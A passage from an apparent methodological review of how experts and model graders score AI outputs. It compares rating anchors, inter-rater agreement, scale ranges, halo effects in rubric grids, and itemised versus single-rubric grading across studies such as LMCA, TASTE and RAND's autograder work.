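The threshold also creates a boundary problem because it sits exactly on an anchor, the description of a text that is significantly ambiguous but whose direction a reader can make out. Raters could easily give such a text either 0.49 or 0.50. If a model gives it 0.80 for clarity, this adds 0.03 to the loss when the expert wrote 0.50, but 0.155 when the expert wrote 0.49. Asking experts a yes/no question about whether they understood the critique would at least make them choose the branch deliberately.

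Cooper and colleagues note that many imprecise critiques are plainly bad, and that once a rater has seen this, a careful estimate of their strength may have little value. They say the form does not reliably capture the judgement "clearly not satisfactory", although the clarity score comes close. An overall score of 0 does not capture it either, because it covers both a perfectly clear critique that misses its target and a text that makes no sense. The researchers plan to consider additions to the rating system. A separate box for this verdict would let raters skip the finer questions, but it would also give them another boundary to judge.

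### Agreement before and after discussion

To test their own consistency, Cooper and colleagues took 52 random critiques of 19 positions. Four raters scored all of them, a fifth scored the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. At this stage, no rater saw anyone else's scores. The raters then discussed their differences and revised their ratings, in two meetings totalling 7 to 8 hours and also in writing. They were instructed to change a score only for a reason to do with the texts, not because others disagreed.

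The next table gives the average distance from the raters' final average, measured with the custom loss. Each range runs from the closest rater to the furthest.

| | 23 critiques that all six rated | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.064–0.149 | 0.081–0.127 |
| Ratings after discussion | 0.044–0.065 | 0.058–0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.153 | 0.169 |

Discussion brought the raters much closer together, but the figures slightly overstate their agreement because each person's final rating is part of the average. The raters who had talked to each other also set the final standard, and a new group of experts might have set a different one.

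Most of the improvement may have come from rereading rather than discussion. Before the meetings, Cooper reread the critiques and checked nearly all her own ratings, which reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Since every rater ended between 0.058 and 0.069, rereading accounts for at least 70 percent of her total improvement. She could see ratings from the best model graders as she reread, but felt that they helped little compared with the second reading. This evidence comes from only one rater, and her reread scores may have pulled the group's average towards her. Still, a second reading takes far less expert time than a meeting of four to six experts.

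Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the position or the critique, or from different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Large disagreements about correctness often came from simple mistakes, because raters had estimated the proportion of true statements by eye. They usually resolved these quickly once they looked again. A rubric could prevent some of these errors by asking raters to list the false statements first.

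In most cases where raters had disagreed widely, any two of them ended within 0.3 of each other. In one case, raters agreed closely on a critique's strength although they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was right. This supports the decision to rate arguments instead of conclusions.

Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was about a critique of the claim that lack of money does not reduce a person's freedom. The critique compares somebody born without legs with somebody whose government removed their legs at birth, and raises the question of why only one of them should count as unfree to walk. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison.

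The third concerned a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Its overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, a range of more than half the scale. The rubric has a rule written for this problem, under which a point loses strength if anybody who held the position would already know it, but the raters still disagreed about whether this point was that obvious.

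### Where on the scale experts agree

Cooper and colleagues report that differences in strength were hard to settle between about 0.2 and 0.8, where they sometimes discussed gaps of less than 0.3 without finding any concrete reason for them. Near the ends of the scale, even the gap between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had a reason, such as a different interpretation or a consideration that one person had missed. This is the raters' impression of their own discussions, and they give no counts.

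The anchors probably explain this. To choose between 0 and 0.1, a rater checks whether the critique makes any successful point, and can quote the point if it does. To choose between 0.5 and 0.7, the rater has to decide how much "substantially" requires. The basic threshold model assumes equal noise across the scale, which does not seem to hold here. If raters cannot explain gaps of up to 0.3, they can perhaps distinguish only two or three scores between 0.2 and 0.8, although the form accepts many more.

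An evaluator can use this when choosing which disagreements to discuss. A gap between scores of 0 and 0.2 probably comes from an error that somebody can find. The same gap between 0.45 and 0.65 may not involve an error, and averaging the two scores takes less time than a meeting. The researchers' other measure of model error follows the same reasoning. It checks whether the model ranks each pair of critiques of one position as the expert does, and weights a mistake by the gap between the expert's scores. Reversing two critiques that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 counts as an error of only 0.02, because the expert may have ranked them in that order by chance.

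### The larger release and a trained judge

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger version of LMCA with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. There are only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques have a single rating. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, so a model's score still depends heavily on how one person applies the rubric.

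The scoring has also changed. According to the research group Epoch AI, the current LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Adding a constant to all of a model's ratings, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the correlation. A model that gave 0.5 to every worthless critique and 1 to every perfect one, with the rest in proportion, would score 100, even though its ratings would be too high at every anchor below the top. The score therefore measures whether a model orders and spaces critiques as the experts do, but not whether it uses 0.5 correctly. A large group of obviously bad critiques can also raise the correlation, as shared failures do.

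The researchers estimate that noise in the experts' ratings would limit even a model with the best possible judgement to a score of about 85. If the noise is random, about 72 percent ($0.85^2$) of the variation in the experts' scores reflects real differences between critiques.

LMCA makes up 60 percent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other 40 percent is split equally between a test of logical consistency and a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Claude Opus 5 led the index on August 10, 2026 with 73.6 points, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. In a few cases, the index substitutes another model's answer when a model refuses. Because the two smaller tests can contribute at most 40 points, Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA scores are still well below 85, and loosely expect models to approach that limit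 in about a year. After that, a model's remaining disagreements with the experts could be due to the experts' errors as easily as its own.

Other researchers already use LMCA as a secondary check. For example, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues use it in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) to see what else changes when they train a model to avoid risk.

The ratings can also serve as training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B to rate critiques with a single digit from 0 to 9. The training target was a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so a prediction one digit away was penalised much less than a distant one. Weighted kappa similarly penalises disagreements between neighbouring scores less. The training closed about half of the gap in ranking error between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8.

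Most of the gain came from weak critiques. One set of test items contained 58 critiques written by a language model that the expert had scored at 0.1 or below. The original model gave these an average of 0.72 and scored 29 percent of them at 0.9 or more. After training, it scored none of them that high. The original model gave lower scores to 42 equally weak critiques by humans, with an average of 0.62 and 10 percent at 0.9 or more.

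Fluent writing may have misled the original model, but the dataset also played a part, because Cooper and colleagues had partly selected for model-written critiques that earlier graders disagreed about or overrated. The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not merely learned the original phrasing. Its success with bad critiques fits the raters' view that judgements near 0 have clear reasons, but it is not strong evidence about the middle of the scale, because the original model had more room to improve at the bottom.

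### Research proposals scored from 1 to 5

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 research proposals. A system built on Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own and stated how confident they were about each group of three. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Scoring the 15 proposals for five questions took 90 minutes, and discussing them took another 60.

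Raters use the anchors to compare each idea with the work of a type of author. The mentors and scholars in the table are from AI safety research fellowships.

| Overall score | Anchor | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An idea at the level of a mentor, an experienced full-time researcher | 20 |
| 4 | A research scholar on a good day | 130 |
| 3 | A research scholar | 397 |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model, but weak for a human | 379 |
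| 1 | A typical idea from a language model | 145 |

People who know the fellowships can grasp these anchors quickly, but the anchors name few features that a rater could point to in a proposal. A 4 differs from a 3 only in being what a scholar would propose on a good day, so a rater has to know what scholars usually propose. The two lowest anchors also shift as language models improve, so a 2 given in 2026 may not mean the same as a 2 given in 2028. The rubric does give some further guidance, for instance that a 3 would sound normal if a scholar pitched it over lunch.

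Baig and colleagues measured agreement by looking at which of two proposals a researcher scored higher and checking whether the researchers in the other discussion pair preferred the same one. Random choices would match 50 percent of the time. Comparing across pairs is a stricter check on discussion than LMCA's rating test, because the people who confirm a judgement did not take part in the conversation that produced it.

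| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The initial 53 percent is barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise to 68 percent, which counts only strongly confident judgements made after discussion. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which fell slightly across all judgements, from 53 to 49 percent. Among confident judgements, agreement rose by 9 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points either way, because there were only 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and that researcher's agreement with the other pair was 62 percent, compared with 59 percent across all their judgements before discussion.

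Averaging a confident researcher's first scores with those of the discussion partner gave only 57 percent agreement, which was lower than after discussion. If this difference is real, discussion did more than average the two sets of scores. But the comparison rests on just 44 pairs of proposals.

The size of the score gap made a clearer difference. When a confident researcher's revised scores for two proposals differed by at least two points, the other pair agreed in 15 of 18 cases (83 percent), which is compatible with a true rate of about 61 to 94 percent. Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions, which yielded 135 comparisons with a gap of at least two points. There, agreement rose from 64 to 79 percent.

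When the larger gaps are removed from the published totals, estimated agreement on proposals exactly one point apart is about 61 percent, whether the proposals answer the same question or different ones. A one-point difference on this scale is therefore a poor predictor of which proposal another expert would prefer, even when the first expert is confident. The estimate for different questions comes from about 700 comparisons, but these are far from independent because they reuse the same scores many times.

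The paper's main text gives 58 and 18 pairs of proposals for the 68 and 83 percent figures, but the chart beside it gives 65 and 19. The smaller counts match an appendix chart that leaves out ties, which probably explains the difference.

From these ratings, Baig and colleagues built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals, each with a confident judgement and a rating gap of at least two points. Other researchers agreed with its labels 77 percent of the time, but 38 of the 92 labels come from one person. The best model they tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent of the labels with the researchers' rubric and 46 percent without it. So the rubric seems to contain something useful, although models did not always follow it. Under the rubric, raters should ignore how well a proposal answers its question, but when models compared two proposals for the same question, they based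 42 percent of their choices mainly on this. When the researchers hid the question, five models' agreement with the labels rose by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs concerned.

### How much of the disagreement concerns the rubric

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 summarise the disagreements, work out a list of causes and assign a main cause to each of 129 cases. The last column of the table below is a judgement about what could help.

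| Main cause | Share | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems will behave | 23% | Specialists, or evidence |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A rule in the rubric |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | A second reading |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | A short literature summary |
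| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer proposals |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers its question | 5% | A clearer instruction in the rubric |

Only the disagreements about weights and fit to the question, about 34 of the 129 cases (26 percent), concern the rubric directly. Even if every case under "other" involved the rubric, the share would be 45 percent. Better wording could therefore remove at most about half of these disagreements, and probably closer to a quarter.

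A rubric could address the larger of the two causes by ranking importance, tractability and novelty, but this would impose a preference that the experts don't share. The current rubric doesn't rank them. The overall score is meant to be a rough average of the research question and the approach, unless one matters more in that field. In one recorded discussion, one researcher preferred a simple first check of whether attacks on a model's safety training leave traces, while the other thought the idea lacked novelty. Each understood the other's reason, and they agreed to disagree.

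No category covers confusion between neighbouring scores. This is weak evidence that such confusion was rare, because the discussions were mainly about which proposal was better. If two researchers rank three proposals in the same order, but one scores them 2, 3 and 4 and the other scores them 1, 2 and 3, they have little to discuss. Their different use of the scale would appear only when somebody compares their scores across questions.

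### When discussion helps

Experts seem to agree much more in LMCA than in *TASTE*, although the two projects measure agreement differently. The LMCA anchors, which define a score as a share of lost confidence, may be part of the reason, but several other explanations are at least as good. LMCA contains many plainly bad critiques, and its average overall score is only a little above 0.3. The system behind *TASTE* drafted 80 proposals per question and kept three, and 72 percent of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3. Ratings of similar texts tend to show low agreement, as with the intraclass correlation. The LMCA raters had also worked on the same project for a long time, while the *TASTE* researchers sometimes judged areas outside their expertise. It is also probably easier to tell whether an argument works than whether a research project will.

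The discussions also differed in length. The LMCA meetings allowed nearly nine minutes per critique, and the *TASTE* pairs had four minutes per proposal. With at least four people in each LMCA meeting, nine minutes is more than half an hour of expert time per critique, in addition to the original ratings.

Discussion should help most when one person has information that the other lacks. In both projects, raters often disagree because one of them has misread a sentence, missed an earlier paper or overlooked an interpretation, and a colleague can point this out. A brief meeting is much less likely to change anyone's view of how future AI systems will behave. Rereading takes less time than a meeting and may provide much of the benefit, so an evaluator could first ask each rater to reread, then hold meetings only where large disagreements remain.

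Agreement after a meeting can also come from politeness. In the discussion about attacks on safety training, the researcher who liked the simple check eventually rated it equal to the colleague's favourite, though neither had changed their view of what matters. Cooper and colleagues keep every original rating with its revision and ask raters to note why they changed it, so an analyst can tell a corrected misreading from a concession.

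## Controlled comparisons of scoring formats

LMCA and *TASTE* differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how the choice of scale affects agreement. A controlled comparison keeps the outputs fixed and changes the scoring format. Researchers have compared different number ranges, different rubric layouts, and overall versus itemised scores, but in many of these studies only language models did the scoring.

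### The range of the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, included pairs of sentences to rate for similarity, statements to rate for toxicity and answers to open-ended questions. Every rater used all three scales, and the students saw the scales and the items in random order.

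| Scale | ICC among students | ICC among models | ICC, student average with model average | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models match people best on the 0-to-5 scale, but its pooled lead over 0 to 100 is only 0.013. For sentence similarity, 0 to 100 did better (0.928 against 0.905), and for the open-ended questions of the benchmark MT-Bench, 0 to 10 did best. The lead also depends on settings unrelated to the scale. When the researchers made Gemini 2.5 Flash's sampling slightly less random, the advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 rose from −0.002 to 0.084. This change is much larger than the pooled lead, so the pooled lead is weak evidence that 0 to 5 is better.

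The drop in agreement on the 0-to-10 scale is larger but odd, because if a wider range made scoring harder, agreement on 0 to 10 should fall between that on the other two scales. The panel figures in the table are for the average of twelve students' scores. They imply an ICC for a single student of about 0.65 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.57 on 0 to 10 and 0.63 on 0 to 100. The six women agreed equally well on 0 to 5 and 0 to 10 (panel ICCs of 0.933 and 0.932), while the six men dropped from 0.904 to 0.836. One or two men who used the 0-to-10 scale in an unusual way could have caused the whole drop.

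A model's scores on two scales are not always interchangeable. With all scores converted to a common range, the ICC between a model's scores on the three scales averaged 0.95 for toxic statements but only 0.74 for MT-Bench, where the small model Mistral 7B had an ICC of 0.48. Two evaluations of open-ended answers can therefore differ simply because one used a scale of 0 to 5 and the other 0 to 100.

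Raters could use fractions on every scale, so they could give 3.5 out of 5 as well as 7 out of 10. The study varied the range of numbers but did not limit how many scores a rater could choose from. An older survey experiment, *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), did limit the number of choices. Preston and Colman had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, on scales with 2 to 11 categories and on a 101-point scale. Scales with two, three or four categories did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and discriminating power. Results on those measures improved with more categories, up to about seven.

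That pattern fits the threshold model, in which each additional category removes less error than the one before. Customers rate their own separate visits, though, so such a survey can measure how consistently each person answers but not whether two experts would give the same proposal the same score. A rubric author also has to write an anchor for every score, and writing seven distinguishable anchors is much harder than putting seven boxes on a form.

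The two studies don't contradict each other, because someone who uses half points on a 0-to-5 scale can choose from eleven scores. Preston and Colman's result is a reason to be wary of scales with fewer than five categories when small differences in quality matter. Neither study had experts apply an anchored rubric to AI output, so they aren't a good reason to prefer a 0-to-5 scale for that purpose.

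### A grid that made nine scores move together

The halo effect is the tendency of ratings on separate qualities to follow a general impression. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after noticing that raters' estimates of a man's intelligence, industry and technical skill were closely correlated. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, argue that the layout of a rubric can produce the same pattern, which most explanations attribute to the rater.

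One study examined the marking of stories by schoolchildren in Western Australia, where about 200 trained raters a year scored tens of thousands of scripts. The rubric was a grid with nine criteria, including an overall judgement. Seven of the nine had scores from 0 to 7. The children's totals clustered near 9, 18 and 27, the totals for scoring 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. About 55 percent of the children had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. Their reading and mathematics results had no such peaks.

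Humphry and Heldsinger give two reasons why a grid might do this. If raters can see only three levels of paragraphing but the form has eight, the easiest way to choose among the extra levels is to use an overall impression or the score on another criterion. Giving every criterion the same number of levels also encourages overlapping descriptions. At level 2 of the old grid, the criterion for story form required a beginning and a complication, and the one for organisation required two or more connected ideas, which a story with a beginning and a complication will almost always have.

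The researchers tested these explanations in turn. They first gave 27 raters 632 scripts and had each rater mark only one criterion, so that nine people scored each script without seeing one another's marks. The scores still moved together. Humphry and Heldsinger conclude that a general impression was not the main cause, but this goes a little too far. The test does rule out raters copying their own earlier marks, but every rater still read the whole story, and nine people who all enjoyed it could independently give it similar scores. The same limit applies to software such as Autorubric, which sends each item to the model grader in a separate request to reduce halo effects. One verdict can't influence the next, but each request still contains the whole output.

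In another trial, 20 raters marked 300 scripts using descriptions that no longer overlapped, though most criteria still had the same number of levels. The apparent halo shrank only modestly. The team then rebuilt the rubric from about 100 sample stories and gave each criterion as many levels as they could distinguish. Vocabulary and sentence structure got seven levels, while paragraphing got three. Under the old grid, the distribution of total scores had shown three peaks in five successive years. For the next three years, under the new rubric, it was a smooth curve with one peak.

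Different children took the test each year, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern, which was stable for five years and disappeared when the form changed. A bigger problem is that the criteria changed along with the number of levels. Punctuation, for example, became two criteria.

A smooth curve also doesn't prove that the halo disappeared, because the new scales could remove the peaks even if no rater judged the criteria separately. Suppose a rater bases every score on one overall impression of a story, dividing the range of impressions equally among each scale's levels. On nine identical 0-to-7 scales, all the scores would change together, giving only eight possible totals. The new scales have three, four, five, six or seven levels, so their scores would change at different points, giving 18 possible totals.

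The raters' own accounts and the patterns of scores across criteria are better evidence, and both led Humphry and Heldsinger to conclude that raters were making finer distinctions. In a separate study, twenty judges compared scripts in pairs, and their results correlated at 0.92 with totals from the new rubric. Because those judges were choosing the better script overall, the correlation is evidence that the totals are sensible, but not that the criteria are independent.

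The internal reliability of the scores fell slightly after the change, from 0.96 to 0.94. Humphry and Heldsinger do not regard this as a loss, because reliability looks high when different criteria receive duplicate scores. Anyone who writes an AI rubric and sees very high consistency between items should check whether raters are giving most outputs a row of identical scores. The layout most likely to cause this is that of the four-item version of the water-filter rubric, which scores every item from 1 to 5.

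A rubric also doesn't guarantee that raters attend to what it describes. Humphry and Heldsinger cite a 2010 experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn, in which people graded a piece of writing once with a rubric and once without. The mechanics of the writing influenced them more than its content, even when they used the rubric.

### Two results in favour of itemised scores

*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) compared an itemised score with a direct one for diabetes treatment plans. Four open-weight models wrote plans for 16 invented patients, once from the case alone and once with reference documents the researchers had prepared. The same models then graded all 128 plans on seven questions, such as whether the plan adjusted doses correctly.

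In the itemised format, the grader received a patient-specific rubric that three senior diabetes specialists had checked. The grader scored each required element 0 if the plan omitted or contradicted it, 1 if the plan partly addressed it and 2 if the plan fully addressed it. The final score was the share of available points the plan earned. For example, a plan that scored 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 on five elements would get 5 of 10 points, or 50 percent. In the direct format, the grader saw no patient-specific criteria and gave the plan a single score from 0 to 100.

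| | Direct score | Itemised score |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the seven questions | 74 to 78 | 27 to 66 |
| Lead of plans written with reference documents | 10 to 17 points | 20 to 72 points |
| Scores of 80 or more | 41 to 52% | 11 to 34% |

Direct scoring made nearly every plan look fairly good. The largest drop from direct scoring to the rubric, 50 points, was on cost-effectiveness, which in this study meant meeting Korean health insurance reimbursement rules. A model that doesn't know those rules cannot check them, but it can still produce a plausible score of 75. The format also changed which system looked better. Gemma 4's plans scored higher than Qwen 3.5's on all seven questions under direct scoring and lower on all seven with the rubric.

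Baek and colleagues had no clinicians score the plans, so it is unknown whether the wider gap between plans is more accurate. They attribute the widening to the match between the rubric's criteria and the content that the reference documents helped the models include. One grader, Nemotron, also became much less repeatable, with the standard deviation between its repeated runs rising from 5.7 to 12.6 points.

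The main difficulty is that the itemised grader had more information and also had to answer in smaller steps. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. A third format could have done so, by showing the grader the patient-specific rubric and asking for one number from 0 to 100. Without it, the study is good evidence for telling graders what a particular patient needs, but it isn't evidence that they should score each element separately.

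Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared scores from their system, RubricsTree, with human judgements. RubricsTree has more than 100 yes/no items arranged as a tree, and a model picks the branches relevant to a user's health question. Each branch divides its weight equally among its sub-branches, so if there are five main branches and one of them has four items, each of those items carries one twentieth of the total. They compared it with an earlier framework in which a model scores answers against general principles.

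The grader's agreement with six experts (a physician and five other health specialists) rose from an ICC of 0.291 under the earlier framework to 0.876 with RubricsTree. Cohen's kappa for individual criteria rose from 0.431 to 0.787. Agreement improved for all four types of question, including interpreting a user's health data (0.567 to 1.000) and explaining a medical topic (0.304 to 0.657).

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that didn't need expert scores. They replaced users' real measurements, such as glucose or blood pressure, with plausible false ones and had the health assistant answer again. A good evaluation should score the new answer lower. RubricsTree did so in 97 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the type of question, and the earlier framework did so in 49 to 58 percent. When the researchers removed important instructions, RubricsTree detected only 63 to 76 percent of the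 changes, so its items are better at detecting wrong numbers than missing guidance.

These differences are large, but RubricsTree changes the questions, their number, their selection and the way their answers add up, all at once. The kappas are also hard to compare because each measures agreement on a different set of criteria. Experts and a model will more easily agree on whether an answer uses the correct blood-pressure reading than on whether it follows a broad principle. The high kappa shows that the experts and the model read the items alike, but not that the total matches what a physician thinks of the whole answer. The ICC has the same weakness if the experts' totals came from the same items.

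### RAND's case for a single rubric

The research organisation RAND reached the opposite conclusion in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), which tested five ways for a model to apply a rubric. The simplest puts the whole rubric into one prompt and asks for one score. A list-of-items method asks a separate yes/no question about each required element and adds up the answers. Criteria decomposition has a language model break a descriptive rubric into weighted subcriteria. The other two rewrite the prompt, either by having a model refine the rubric or by automatically searching for wording that works well on synthetic examples.

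Five models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, small versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku) graded four sets of texts that already had human reference scores. In the table, error is the average distance between a model's score and the human score, as a share of the scale, averaged here over the five models.

| Texts | Human reference score | Itemised method | Error, single rubric | Error, itemised | Models that did better with the single rubric |
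|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | Overall score from 1 to 6 | Model-written subcriteria | 12.9% | 15.6% | 5 of 5 |
| 596 responses to harmful requests | Sum of three people's ratings | Model-written subcriteria | 11.9% | 25.7% | 5 of 5 |
| 48 biology answers | Average of three experts, with a list of 1 to 22 criteria per question | List of items | 16.8% | 14.6% | 2 of 5 |
| 70 attempts by AI agents to obtain a DNA sequence | Task success from 0 to 6 | List of items | 5.8% | 9.2% | 5 of 5 |

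Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. Their headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing these models with weaker ones, such as an older model trained specifically for grading. The weaker models also used the single rubric, so the figure does not measure its advantage over itemised scoring. The single rubric did better than itemised scoring by about 3 points for the essays and the DNA task and by 14 for the harmful requests, but was 2 points worse for the biology answers.

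Itemising reduced the three smaller models' error on the biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3 to 15.5 percent, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0 to 14.4 percent. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria at once. With only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error, and Haiku's is borderline. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so a weakness in the small models may matter less for current graders.

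The poor results for decomposition may be due more to the subcriteria used than to the idea of splitting a rubric. A language model wrote the subcriteria, an algorithm fitted their weights to 85 synthetic examples, and a human reviewer made no changes. By contrast, a physician-led panel developed the items in RubricsTree over several rounds, using about 4,000 real user questions.

The harmful requests also put an averaged score at a disadvantage. If a model plainly refuses, all three people give 0, so the reference score is 0. A total built from nine subcriteria will probably be slightly above 0, because a polite refusal can still earn points on one of them. Each such case adds to the error even if the subcriteria rank the responses correctly.

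Rewriting the rubric worked worst on this set. After a model refined it to be clearer and more detailed, the error was 44 to 52 percent, compared with 10 to 15 percent for the original wording. On the essays, the refined rubric did about as well as the original for most models. An evaluator who has a model refine an expert rubric should therefore test the new version against expert scores before using it.

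### Yes/no, ordered and unordered items

An author who splits a rubric into items has to choose a type for each one. Rao and Callison-Burch used three types in the rubric for their 100 chatbot conversations. Factual accuracy is a yes/no item, response length has unordered categories, and satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity have ordered levels. The grader, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the reference label in 87 percent of cases for factual accuracy and 81 percent for length, but in less than 60 percent for each ordered item.

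Rao and Callison-Burch warn against concluding that yes/no items are the most reliable, because their rubric has only one yes/no item and one unordered item, and either could be easy for reasons unrelated to its type. Fewer options also make chance matches more likely. Naturalness, an ordered item, had a quadratic kappa of 0.72, and factual accuracy had a plain kappa of 0.64, but the two kinds of kappa are not comparable. Despite the 81 percent for length, the grader recognised only 14 percent of the responses that were too long, compared with 70 percent of those that were too short. Another limitation is that a language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels.

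The test on chemistry exams used only yes/no items, so the type of item can't explain why the grader's agreement with human marks differed between items. Teaching assistants had marked 1,240 student answers on 27 items. In one run on the test portion, the grader's kappa with these marks was highest, at 0.93, for an item about the charge that an electron feels. It was lowest, at −0.39, for an item that gave credit if a student "partially explains" a relationship, where the grader matched the human mark in 5 of 32 cases.

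The rubric has another item for explaining the same relationship fully. The grader judges each item alone, so it may have counted a full explanation as a partial one too, while the teaching assistants probably credited only one item. Replacing the two yes/no questions with one ordered item, with the levels "none", "partial" and "full", would have removed the problem. The exams' other "partially explains" item also did badly, with 14 of 31 matches.

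The chemistry results also show whether graders are more careful with important items. The original data did not include weights, but Rao and Callison-Burch used the students' total marks to estimate them at about 1 or 2 points. Sorting the published results by weight gives the following.

| Weight | Items | Decisions that matched the human mark | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 point | 19 | 474 of 578 (82%) | 0.51 |
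| About 2 points | 8 | 189 of 241 (78%) | 0.55 |
| About 1 point, without the two "partially explains" items | 17 | 455 of 515 (88%) | 0.59 |

Agreement was no better on the items that count double. The comparison is rough because that group has only 8 items, but it gives reason not to assume that a heavily weighted item is clear. An error on a 2-point item also moves the total twice as far as an error on a 1-point item.

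What an item assesses seems to matter more. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade AI-written research reports on 931 yes/no items. The models disagreed on 28 percent of their verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15 percent of those about lists of facts or depth of coverage.

### Why the results conflict

The studies for and against itemised scoring gave their graders different alternatives to it and measured success differently.

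| Study | Itemised format | Alternative | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | Elements required for each patient | Direct score without those elements | Gap between better and worse plans |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes/no items from a panel led by a physician | Scores on general principles | Agreement with six experts |
| Dev and colleagues | Expert lists or model-written subcriteria | The complete rubric in one prompt | Distance from human scores |

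In the two studies where itemised scoring did better, the alternative left out the specific criteria, whereas the single prompt in RAND's comparison contained the complete rubric. A simple explanation that fits all three results is that graders do much better when they know exactly what to look for, but asking them to judge each point separately adds little and can do harm. No experiment here tests this explanation directly. If it is correct, a direct score with the patient-specific rubric, which the diabetes study did not include, would do nearly as well as the itemised one.

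The choice of target matters as much. In the water-filter example, the expert gave the proposal an overall 3 out of 5, which is 50 percent if 1 counts as zero and 5 as 100. The checklist gave it 71 percent. Suppose a model grader answers every checklist item exactly as the expert would. Its error is zero if the target is the expert's item verdicts, but 21 points if the target is the expert's overall score, because the checklist combines the items differently from the expert.

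RAND's results roughly follow this pattern. Itemised scoring did worse where the target was an overall judgement, as with the essays, and better on average for the biology answers, where the experts had worked from lists of criteria. This may be a coincidence, since there were only four sets of texts and two different ways of itemising. Raters can also disagree on items but agree on the overall score. In LMCA, raters who split a critique's effect differently between strength and centrality could still agree on the product of the two.

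RAND's measure is the distance between a grader's score and an expert's overall score. An expert who gives an overall score can overlook an omission that an item would have caught. If the itemised score is lower for that reason, the difference is still counted as the grader's error. The measure is right for someone who wants to predict the expert's overall score, but it can't be used to tell whether itemised scoring would improve on that score.

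### What applies to human experts

Nearly all the evidence on itemised scoring comes from model graders. In the studies by Baek and colleagues and by Dev and colleagues, models did all the scoring used to compare formats. RAND also recruited six non-experts, but they used only the single rubric. The experts in the RubricsTree study and the chemistry teaching assistants supplied the standard for judging the model grader. None of these studies had the same experts score the same outputs in both formats.

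The studies of people concern other choices: the range of numbers (Li and colleagues' students), the number of categories (Preston and Colman's customers) and the layout of a grid (the Australian markers). Only the Australian markers were trained to apply a detailed rubric to someone else's work, so that study is the most relevant to expert ratings of AI output, even though it is about children's stories.

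Some of the benefits for model graders may not carry over to experts. The patient-specific rubric corrected model graders' tendency to give almost everything about 75 out of 100. The researchers in *TASTE* had no such tendency, since their overall scores averaged about 2.5 out of 5. A model can also answer 22 questions in separate requests, with no memory of its other answers, whereas an expert reads the output once, remembers earlier answers and gets tired. If the items also share the same levels, the expert may repeat one opinion across several of them.

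Checklist items could help experts in a way they don't help models. Many large disagreements in LMCA and *TASTE* came from a misread sentence or a missed consideration, and a question about a specific element makes a reader go back and look for it. A fair test would give every expert the same written criteria, have half of them give one overall score and the other half score each item, and then swap the formats for a second set of outputs. The evaluator should record time as well as agreement, because the hours spent on a long checklist could instead be used to get a second expert's overall score.

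## How failed outputs have been recorded in practice

Two evaluations from May 2026 gave failed outputs the lowest quality score. This hides how often a system fails, but both reports include enough detail to work out the consequences. School examiners and translation researchers have used separate labels for such cases, though the newest translation evaluations have mostly dropped theirs.

### Refusals on a five-point scale

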